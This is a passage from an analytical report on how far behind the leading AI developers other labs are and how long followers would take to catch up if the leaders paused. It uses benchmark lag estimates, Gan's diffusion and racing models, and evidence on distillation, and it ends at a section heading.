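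Google was slightly further back in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave its Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out around 1 September. Google was about six weeks behind Anthropic by public release dates. The lag was four weeks if counted from 30 September, when Google gave the model to selected partners.

The gap between countries is longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so the average is a poor guide to any particular month.

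The newest estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the Progress Index, a scale the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Raschka compared each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

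Raschka's figure for Kimi was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will continue to until a better open-weight model appears. The true lag probably doesn't grow this way, since Moonshot presumably kept working in November. An analyst should therefore look at both the figure at release and the current one.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap between open and closed models with data from METR, the outside evaluator. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla reports that the best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. Open models therefore lag by 5.5 × log₂ 1.74, or about 4.4 months.

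Governments test Chinese models too, mostly for dangerous abilities. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's latest results, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest the gap has broadly held. On three new simulated networks, Kimi did about as well as a model Anthropic had released in June. Kimi came out in October and its weights in November, a lag of four to five months.

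In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a somewhat longer lag using a version of the ECI restricted to cybersecurity. The leading open-weight model in that comparison was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

| Comparison | Measure | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI behind Anthropic | ECI | About zero | November 2026 |
| Google behind Anthropic | ECI | Four to six weeks | October 2026 |
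| Chinese behind US models | ECI | Seven months on average | Since 2023 |
| Open-weight behind closed | ECI | Four months on average | Early 2026 |
| Open-weight behind closed | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed | Progress Index | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo behind closed | Progress Index | 177 days | 3 December 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 behind closed | Cybersecurity ECI | Six to seven months | October 2026 |
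| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed | UK hacking tests | Four to five months | December 2026 |

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparisons between countries and those between open and closed models overlap heavily and do not independently confirm each other.

### Why the measures disagree

Some published figures make the gap look far smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent. These figures could be correct even if the lag is several months, because when the leading models get nearly everything right on a test, followers score only slightly lower. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024 on tests where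 GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, scored 95.5, a difference of about 1.5 percent.

Harder tests spread the models out again. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. Four days later, the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Fable 5.2 had been out for weeks on both dates, so a sudden American advance can't explain the difference.

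Huxiu attributed the wider gap partly to a new version of the index, which gives 60 percent of its weight to unpublished questions and 55 percent to complex tasks for AI agents. It also reported that the best American score had risen by seven points in just over a month while the best Chinese score rose by one. Both explanations are plausible, but if the index used different tests in January, when the gap was four points, Huxiu's comparison is weak evidence that the lag changed.

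Unpublished questions matter because a developer can tune a model to a public test, or train on its answers by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and found that open models were eight to ten months behind on the private tests and four to six on the public ones. Open-weight developers tuning their models more heavily to public tests could explain the difference, but the private tests may also measure different skills. The analysis is older than Raschka's, so its estimates should not replace his, but it gives good reason to suspect that public tests make the lag look shorter than it is.

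Scores also miss models that nobody outside a company has used. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported on 7 November that a research system had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing. The public learned what the model could do from the proof, before any public ranking could include it. It is hard to judge how far ahead the model was, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two days later and the unreleased model may have been a version of it.

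Hidden models can lengthen or shorten the measured lead:

*true lead = measured lead + months the leader kept its model private − months the follower kept its own private*

If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for two months before release, and Moonshot had held Kimi for one, Raschka's figure of 64 days would become about 94. These holding times are invented. The real ones are hard to find out, which is a good reason to ask participants to disclose their internal models before a pause begins.

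Even a perfect measurement of the current gap would describe it when no developer has paused. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese capability comes partly from domestic work and partly from the United States, for example through training on the outputs of American models, and the American contribution might shrink during a pause. The current lag is therefore a starting point for estimating catch-up time.

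### Compute shares and speed

Outside observers can measure compute better than any other input. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. These figures compare countries, but companies rent computing abroad, so a chip's location does not determine who uses it.

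Estimates for individual developers are patchier and mostly compare one company with another:

- Huxiu cited an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip. That is at least 36 times as much as DeepSeek, which would leave DeepSeek with no more than 50,000.
- Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and the gap was wider still for OpenAI.

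These comparisons don't give each developer's share of the world total. Dividing the American 72 percent among the leading laboratories would overstate their shares, because much of it belongs to other companies or serves other purposes.

Followers' lag has not grown nearly as fast as it would if speed were proportional to compute. In that case, a follower with a ninth of the leader's chips would make about 1.3 months of progress in a year while the leader made 12, so its lag would grow by more than ten months every year. In the UK's hacking tests, the lag even shrank between 2025 and July 2026, while the followers had far less compute.

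Followers can use their chips more efficiently and copy what already works. Leaders also spend part of their compute serving customers, which does not directly advance their research. A developer's total compute therefore gives a rough idea of how many experiments it could run, but not how many it does run or how good its ideas are.

Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because extra chips can then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. If he is right, a compute-rich outsider such as Meta may have a larger advantage than the past few years suggest. He also considers the objection that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. If, hypothetically, six American rivals shared the 72 percent equally, each would have 12 percent, barely more than a single Chinese project with all of China's 10 percent.

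### Three versions of a pause in December 2026

If Anthropic paused alone on 3 December, the strongest developer still working would be OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top of the ECI with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The measured lag is about zero, so the pause would hardly delay the frontier. The result would be the same if OpenAI paused and Anthropic continued. A pause by Anthropic on 9 November would have looked more promising because Fable 5.2 was five points ahead, but OpenAI released a model of about the same level before the end of the month.

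Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pause. On 8 December, their models held the top ten places in the Intelligence Index, and the tenth scored 51. MiniMax-M4 was twelfth with 47. If Meta or SpaceXAI had a better public model, it must have been the eleventh, so it was at most four points ahead of MiniMax-M4.

Older data suggest that neither Meta nor SpaceXAI should be ruled out as a close competitor. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in April 2026, a level that American rivals had reached about two months earlier. SpaceXAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's best model from April 2025. Both companies' positions may have changed since then.

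Among developers whose lag has recently been estimated in months, Moonshot is the strongest outsider, at 93 days behind on Raschka's measure. MiniMax may be slightly ahead of Moonshot, since MiniMax-M4 was the top Chinese model on the Intelligence Index five days later. Either way, a pause could delay the frontier by months if all three leaders joined it, but by almost nothing if only one did.

In the last case, every American laboratory pauses, including Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The strongest developer still working is again Moonshot or MiniMax, still about three months behind on the newest general measure. On current scores, the additional American laboratories add little to the starting gap, because the best outsider was probably Chinese already. Amazon would add nothing to it if its best model is Ergo, which is 177 days behind.

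Their membership could still matter later. Meta may be about as far behind as Moonshot but have much better access to chips, so it might catch up with the paused leaders sooner.

| Who pauses | Strongest developer still working | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | About zero |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Moonshot or MiniMax, possibly Meta or SpaceXAI | About three months for Moonshot |
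| All US laboratories | Moonshot or MiniMax | About three months for Moonshot |

Three months is probably too low an estimate of the lead for both of the larger pauses. Raschka counted from the first closed model to match or exceed Kimi's score, which tends to shorten the lag, and Kimi was four to five months behind in the UK's tests. The lead could be longer still if American companies hold back their private models for longer than Moonshot does. An analyst might use four or five months as the central estimate and also try three and eight to see whether the conclusion about a pause changes.

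## How long paused leaders stay ahead

To predict what a pause would do, an analyst needs the *catch-up time*, the number of months a follower would take to reach a leader that had stopped. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the forward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the developer's lead, or backward-looking gap, which describes the past.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which put the American lead over China at about four to eight months but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group reasoned that much of China's progress comes from American work, which Chinese developers could no longer follow if it stopped. It did not show how it arrived at a year. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has since built a model around the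 estimate, which can be used to work out what would have to be true for a six-month lead to last twelve months.

### Gan's model of the takeoff period

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on an index from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate machine-learning engineering. The AI Futures Project calls this milestone the Automated Coder and describes it as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. At 1, AI surpasses top human experts in every field. The time between these points is the *takeoff period*. AI Futures Project members' median estimates for its start range from 2027 to 2030, so Gan's model probably describes a somewhat later pause than one that began in December 2026.

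The leader's progress depends on its compute and on how good its current AI is at research:

*speed of progress = research productivity of the current model × √(compute used for research)*

A developer's speed grows with the square root of its compute, so doubling its speed takes four times the compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone pauses, and that AI at the end of the takeoff period makes research ten times as fast as AI at the start. Progress therefore starts slowly and ends very fast. A leader that puts half its compute into capability research reaches 0.5 after about 15 months and 1 after 18.

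| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Follower's lag | 6 months | Middle of the AI Futures Project's range |
| Catch-up time after a halt | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Return on research compute | Four times the compute doubles the speed | Gan's assumption |
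| Help from better AI | Research ten times faster by the end | Gan's assumption |
| Part of the gap that diffusion closes each month | 10.6 percent | Gan's fit to the lag and catch-up time |
| Diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress | 81 percent | Follows from the fit |

Gan also uses the model to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Each month that a capable AI system is in use adds some risk, each step to a stronger system adds more, and safety research gradually reduces both. Gan set the overall level of risk so that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and set the effect of safety research so that strict risk regulation has a 40 percent chance. Both figures are again the AI Futures Project's judgments. The 75 percent figure is far above the medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers,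 which Gan cites in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The risk figures do not affect catch-up time.

### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

In the model, the follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader's work. If *G* is the capability gap between them, the follower's speed is

*a + δG*

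where *a* is the speed of its own research and *δ* is the fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower that is far behind can learn a lot from the leader, and one that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed. For simplicity, suppose *a* stays constant. If the gap was *G₀* when the pause began, then after *t* months it is

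*G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ*

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time *T*:

*T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a*

The ratio *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both taken at the moment the leader stops. When *u* is 4, diffusion provides four fifths of the follower's progress.

In the earlier example, developer A stopped at 100 while developer B was at 94 and gaining one point a month. B kept that speed and caught up in six months. If 0.8 of B's monthly point came from copying A and only 0.2 from its own research, *δ* is about 13 percent a month.

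| Months after A stops | B's capability | Monthly gain from copying | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 96.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 98.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 99.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 0 | 0.20 |

B closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months, then takes another six to close the last two points. Before the pause, A kept producing new things for B to copy, so B did not slow down. Once A stops, B copies what is left and relies more and more on its own slow research.

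The lead itself, in months, is the gap divided by the follower's speed, *G₀/(a + δG₀)*. If *s* is diffusion's share of the follower's progress before the pause, the formulas combine into a simpler one:

*catch-up time ÷ lead = −ln(1 − s)/s*

If none of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, a six-month lead lasts six months. It lasts about 1.4 times as long if half of that progress comes from diffusion, and twice as long if four fifths does.

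### What the twelve-month estimate implies

Gan ran this calculation in reverse, assuming that catching up takes twelve months and solving for the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. For a six-month lead, the share is about 80 percent. It rises to 94 percent for a four-month lead, which would have to last three times its length, and falls to 58 percent for an eight-month lead. In the full model, where compute grows and AI speeds up research, the share for a six-month lead is 81 percent, and it barely changes if the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18.

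Gan calculated these percentages by taking the AI Futures Project's guess about catch-up time and working out how much copying it requires, so they are not evidence that followers mostly copy. If the guess were nine months, the same six-month lead would imply 58 percent. Gan describes the diffusion share as "model-implied, not directly measured".

A follower with a strong research programme of its own catches up much sooner. In the first four cases below, Gan fixed the lag at six months and held the follower's initial speed constant, but varied how much of the follower's progress came from its own research. In the last case, the follower has as much compute as the leader and no help from diffusion. The middle column shows what share of the leader's compute the follower would need to produce its own research, under the model's square-root rule.

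| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Own research, in terms of the leader's compute | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 50% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months |

The last two rows are easy to check. Since compute doubles every six months, a follower with half of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had six months ago. It therefore takes six months to repeat the leader's last six months of work. A follower with as much compute as the leader has now does the same work in 4.4 months.

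The 1.7 percent in the first row looks too low for China as a whole. Parrack put the American compute advantage at about nine to one, which gives China 11 percent of the American total. If Chinese developers devote the same share of their compute to research as American developers and use it equally well, their own research falls between the second and third rows, and a six-month lead lasts eight or nine months. A comparison of single companies fits Gan's calibration better. Huxiu cited an estimate that OpenAI has at least 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. DeepSeek would then have less than 3 percent of OpenAI's compute and would take between nine and twelve months to catch up.

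The result would change again if China pooled all its compute in one project and each paused American company had only slightly more. That case would be close to the one in the last row. The catch-up time therefore depends on who counts as the leader and the follower. Gan treats each country as a single developer.

### Slowing without stopping

A leader that slows down continues to add to its lead while the follower reduces it. If the leader advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap moves towards

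*G\* = (v − a)/δ*

The leader stays ahead if *v* is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. If *v* is lower, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader reaches the end of the takeoff period first. The follower's total speed before the slowdown doesn't affect this threshold, because the part that comes from copying falls to zero as the follower catches up.

In the example, B's own research adds 0.2 points a month, so A can slow to a fifth of its normal speed without losing the lead. If A slows to a tenth, B overtakes it after about 16 months.

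A narrower lead lasts less time in a full pause, though. If A slows to half speed for a long time, its lead shrinks from six points to a little over two. If A then stopped completely, it would stay ahead for about seven months instead of twelve. Slowing down for a year therefore shortens the time a leader could stay ahead during a later pause.

In Gan's full model, the leader stays ahead if it puts at least 0.86 percent of its compute into capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it puts in only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because the model's follower can do so little research by itself. At equal capability, the leader only has to match the follower's own research, which is worth 1.7 percent of the leader's full-speed amount, and 1.7 percent of 50 is 0.86. If the follower's research were worth a ninth of the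 leader's, as the national compute figures suggest, the same calculation would give a threshold of 5.6 percent. A regulator that relied on 0.86 percent could then accidentally let the follower overtake.

### What followers take from leaders

The best-documented kind of diffusion is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

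Chinese officials and experts reject the accusations. China's commerce ministry said that American officials' charges have no basis in fact or law (Caixin, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). But the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, points out that Chinese researchers have themselves found that Chinese models were distilled from Western ones. It's therefore fairly safe to assume that some distillation happens. Catch-up time depends on how much it contributes, whether or not it was authorised.

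Exchange counts are a very poor measure of that. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, breaks down Anthropic's figures by company and notes that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That doesn't mean DeepSeek depended on Claude a hundredth as much, because exchanges differ in length and value, and DeepSeek could have used other American models. SCSP also counts 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, a period that overlaps with the one in Anthropic's September report, so the two totals can't simply be added.

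In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim about how much distillation matters. They call it the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and allege that it makes their development times "significantly shorter". If that is right, a diffusion share well above half is plausible. But the agencies' summary doesn't include a figure for the time saved. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later updates, but then the agencies' dates are wrong.

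As SCSP acknowledges, benchmark scores also can't separate the effect of distillation from that of a Chinese developer's own engineering. On SCSP's approximate reading of the ECI, the gap between the countries fell from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November. The alleged distillation campaigns were under way the whole time the gap was growing. They might have kept it from growing further, but distillation clearly did not guarantee that Chinese developers would close it.

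Distillation's value also changes over time. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that Claude became a much better teacher when it was unusually good at agentic work (long tasks in which a model uses tools), and that this advantage would fade within months as other models improved. SCSP reports that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Both fit Gan's assumption that followers benefit from whatever capabilities they lack and the leader has. If that is right, distillation would become less useful during a pause, because the leader would release no new models to learn from.

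Other kinds of diffusion need not fade in the same way:

- **Published research.** A pause can stop new papers, but followers may take months to use the old ones. The AI Futures Project names American-discovered algorithms as a source of Chinese progress but doesn't estimate their contribution.
- **Open weights.** Unnamed sources told aiproem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, that Chinese developers keep up because DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others improve it with further training. During an American pause DeepSeek could keep publishing, so followers could keep learning from one another.
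- **Staff.** Yao Shunyu, whom ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) introduces as a principal AI researcher at Tencent, previously worked at OpenAI. A researcher who moves takes along methods that no paper contains. One case can't show how much such moves matter, and a pause could make them more common if paused researchers get bored.
- **Use of the leader's products.** The American agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software work. If participants go on selling such tools, followers can keep using them to speed up their own research. In Gan's formula this would raise *a*, not *δ*, so it would continue after the follower drew level.
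- **Theft.** The AI Futures Project warns that American companies' security is far from good enough to stop a determined government. A follower that stole the leader's newest model could close most of the gap at once, whatever the formula gives.

### Does copying slow down near the end?

Even a precise estimate of the diffusion share would not settle the catch-up time, because the extra six months come from how Gan models copying. Suppose instead that B needs six months to reproduce each of A's advances, however large the gap. When A stops, B still has six months of A's work to reproduce and does so at the usual speed, so it catches up after six months even if it copied everything. In Gan's formula, a follower with no research of its own would never quite catch up.

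SemiAnalysis describes a process closer to this alternative. After a leading laboratory trains an impressive model, the others identify the main advances, reverse-engineer them and build them into their own models. In its data, the time open models took to match the first closed model of a generation halved with each generation. But the leaders kept working throughout, so followers could learn from newer and better models while they caught up with the older one. If the leaders paused, followers would not have those newer models to learn from, and the last part of catching up might take longer than it did in SemiAnalysis's data.

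*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) tests this more directly and doesn't support a large role for diffusion. It finds that developers improve more in the capabilities where they trail their best rival, as Gan's formula predicts. But a developer can trail because its own last model was weak or because its rival's was strong, so the study separated the two. After controlling for the strength of the developer's last model, it found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a stronger new model. If copying closed a fixed part of the gap each month, a stronger rival should have helped.

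One possible explanation is that weaker models have more easy improvements left, which their developers would find with or without a leader. A pause by the leader would then hardly slow them, and the catch-up time would be close to the length of the lead. The researchers caution that their data can't identify the mechanism, and failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding that there is none. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect a six-month lead to take twelve months to close.

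Nobody has measured *δ*, and no leading developer has paused long enough to show what its followers would do. Researchers could estimate it better by tracking a follower's progress after it loses access to a leader's models, ideally comparing it with a similar developer that keeps access. Until then, it seems reasonable to use the lead itself as a low estimate of catch-up time and about twice the lead as a high one, though a well-equipped follower or a stolen model could bring catch-up time below that range.

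| Measured lead | Catch-up time with no diffusion | With half of progress from diffusion | With 80 percent from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 months | 4.2 months | 6.0 months |
| 4 months | 4.0 months | 5.5 months | 8.0 months |
| 5 months | 5.0 months | 6.9 months | 10.1 months |
| 8 months | 8.0 months | 11.1 months | 16.1 months |

If the leading American developers paused together in December 2026 with a lead of four or five months over the best Chinese developer, that developer would take roughly four to ten months to catch up. This estimate uses the simple formula, in which the follower's own research continues at a constant speed.

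### When the frontier starts to move again

During a pause, the frontier does not advance until the first non-participant reaches it. After that, it advances at the speed of the best developer outside the pause, which no longer has a leader to copy. The resulting slowdown can matter as much as the catch-up time.

In the example, B reaches 100 after a year and then advances by 0.2 points a month. If A stays paused for a second year, the frontier reaches only 102.4 by the end of it, compared with 124 if A had never stopped. If B had done all its own research and kept gaining a full point a month, it would have reached 118. The earlier rule that a pause can't delay the frontier by more than the leader's lead therefore holds only if followers keep their speed. If they depend heavily on the leader, a long pause keeps adding to the delay after they catch up.

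Gan's full model produces the same pattern. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. In a run where the leader pauses for 36 months, the follower passes it after 12 months but still hasn't reached the end of the takeoff period at month 39.6. A follower with half the leader's compute and no need for diffusion would move at about 71 percent of the leader's speed once it caught up.

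A developer that starts further behind can reach the frontier first if it improves faster. In the example, another developer, D, could start eight points behind A but have enough chips to gain 0.9 points a month through its own research. D would catch A after about nine months, three months before B, and reach nearly 103 by the end of the year. An analyst who ranked the outsiders only by their scores at the start of the pause would have expected B to catch up first. Meta has much better access to chips than Moonshot, so it could be in D's position even if its current models are no better.

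The frontier is also unlikely to start moving in every field at once. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that a follower can match a leader at coding and remain behind at other work. That follower would have nobody to copy in coding but could still learn from the paused leader in other fields. The ECI might therefore show a standstill for some time after a developer outside the pause had built the most advanced coding model.

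## Whether the remaining developers speed up or slow down

The catch-up times above assume that a developer outside the pause carries on as before. But it may work harder or ease off once its strongest competitors stop.

When a rival pauses, a developer that continues has a better chance of ending up with the best AI and winning most of the market. It can also attract customers who want newer models and researchers who don't want to pause. But if the paused rival was close behind, the remaining developer has less need to hurry. An AI disaster would also hurt the developer that caused it, and a company that now expects to win has more to lose.

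Most of the evidence on this comes from economic models. Their results differ, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about where the danger comes from and whether developers can react to each other.

### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the first of these models. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

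Each team also has some *enmity* towards the others. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is

*safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity*

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

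In this model, a pause by the leader can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.65, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If it pauses, the second team leads the third by only 0.05, and the risk rises to 90 percent. With capabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.5, the leader's pause would instead cut the risk from 90 percent to 30 percent.

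The gap that matters is therefore between the two leading developers outside the pause. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all paused in December 2026, Moonshot and MiniMax would probably be close to each other, possibly with Meta and SpaceXAI nearby. In this model, that would be a bad starting point. But the model determines who finishes first, not when, so we can't use it to estimate how much a pause delays progress at the frontier.

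### What a lab gains and risks by going faster

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three equal labs into the takeoff model from the previous section. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. It spends 5 percent on safety and the rest on customers. The labs do not copy from each other here. Each tries to maximise

*chance of no catastrophe × discount for finishing late × (value of the company + prize × chance of winning it)*

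In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three companies. The prize is commercial leadership, which Gan assumes is worth three times what each company is worth without it. A lab that finishes a year before two equal rivals wins that leadership 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together.

In a race among three labs, finishing a month earlier raises a lab's payoff by 2.75 percent, of which 2.5 points come from better odds of winning the prize and 0.25 from getting the money sooner. A lab will give up that month only if the delay improves everyone's chance of survival by at least 2.75 percent. But a lab that slows alone reduces only its own third of the danger, so a month's delay by all three would have to improve the chance of survival by about 8.3 percent before any one of them was willing to slow by itself.

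Under a *common rule*, one limit on the pace of development that binds every developer, all three labs slow together and their odds of winning don't change. They then lose only 0.25 percent for each month of delay, so they would jointly accept a much slower pace. Racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The common rule that suits the labs best limits that share to 0.06 percent, and they then take 69 months and run a 6 percent risk.

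Gan chose the 50 percent in advance, then adjusted how much the prize depends on finishing early until racing labs would choose that share. When Gan repeats the calculation with a risk of 25 percent instead of the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, the best common rule allows 0.72 percent, which would take about 48 months by the formula below.

### When one of the three nearly stops

If one lab slows, each rival's chance of winning rises. An extra month then changes a rival's odds by more, because each lab's chance is closer to 50% in a race between two strong labs than in a race among three. But the rival is also worth more on average, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe.

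For a small slowdown among *N* equal labs, Gan finds that rivals also slow down if

*prize ÷ value of one company > N(N − 2)*

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two labs, the remaining one always slows. With three, the prize has to be worth more than half of the industry's total value, with four more than two thirds, and with five more than three quarters. A rival is therefore more likely to speed up in a crowded field.

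In the three-lab case of Gan's main calculation, rivals do not respond to a slight slowdown by one lab, because the case falls exactly on the boundary between rivals speeding up and slowing down. They do slow down in response to a large one. When one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

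Gan's formula for the finishing date shows how much time this buys. With the standard assumptions filled in, a lab that puts *x* percent of its compute into research finishes after *T* months, where

*2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)*

For rivals at 35 percent:

1. √(50/35) is 1.195, and 2^(18/12) − 1 is 1.828.
2. Multiplying them gives 2.185, and adding 1 gives 3.185.
3. *T* is 12 × log₂ 3.185, or about 20 months.

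Gan reports only two of the finishing dates in this table, the 18 and 69 months. The others, including the 20 months, are calculated from the formula.

| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' research share | Rivals finish after | Risk | Finish if all three follow the rule | Risk if all three follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no slowdown) | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 18 months | 75% |
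| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 28 months | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 33 months | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 57% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab's near-stop therefore delays the end of the takeoff period by two months, while a common rule would delay it by 51. The near-stop achieves about 4 percent of the common rule's delay and 27 percent of its risk reduction. Most of the reduction from the near-stop does not depend on the rivals slowing down. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because the lab that nearly stopped would no longer be adding its third of the danger. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only about the last four points.

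The two months also exclude any loss from having nobody to copy, since these labs do all their own research.

### Why the White House accord doesn't slow the race

The September accord lets each company choose its own speed. Basu summed it up as an instruction to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In Gan's model, a company that signs the accord still gains 2.75 percent from every month it saves, so it still puts half its compute into research.

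The accord's audits might lead companies to take more care, which could speed them up. Gan finds that if every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, using all the remaining compute, because the added safety would make going fast less dangerous. The risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, but by the formula above the labs would finish in about 16 months instead of 18.

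Nobody knows whether the accord will change safety spending at all, and the 25 percent is only Gan's test case.

Only a common rule or complete openness slows the race in Gan's model. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so they may already have somewhat less to gain from speed than a closed developer. But they can still get ahead of each other, because they can keep a model private until it is ready and keep unfinished research private for longer.

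### A follower that races while the leader waits

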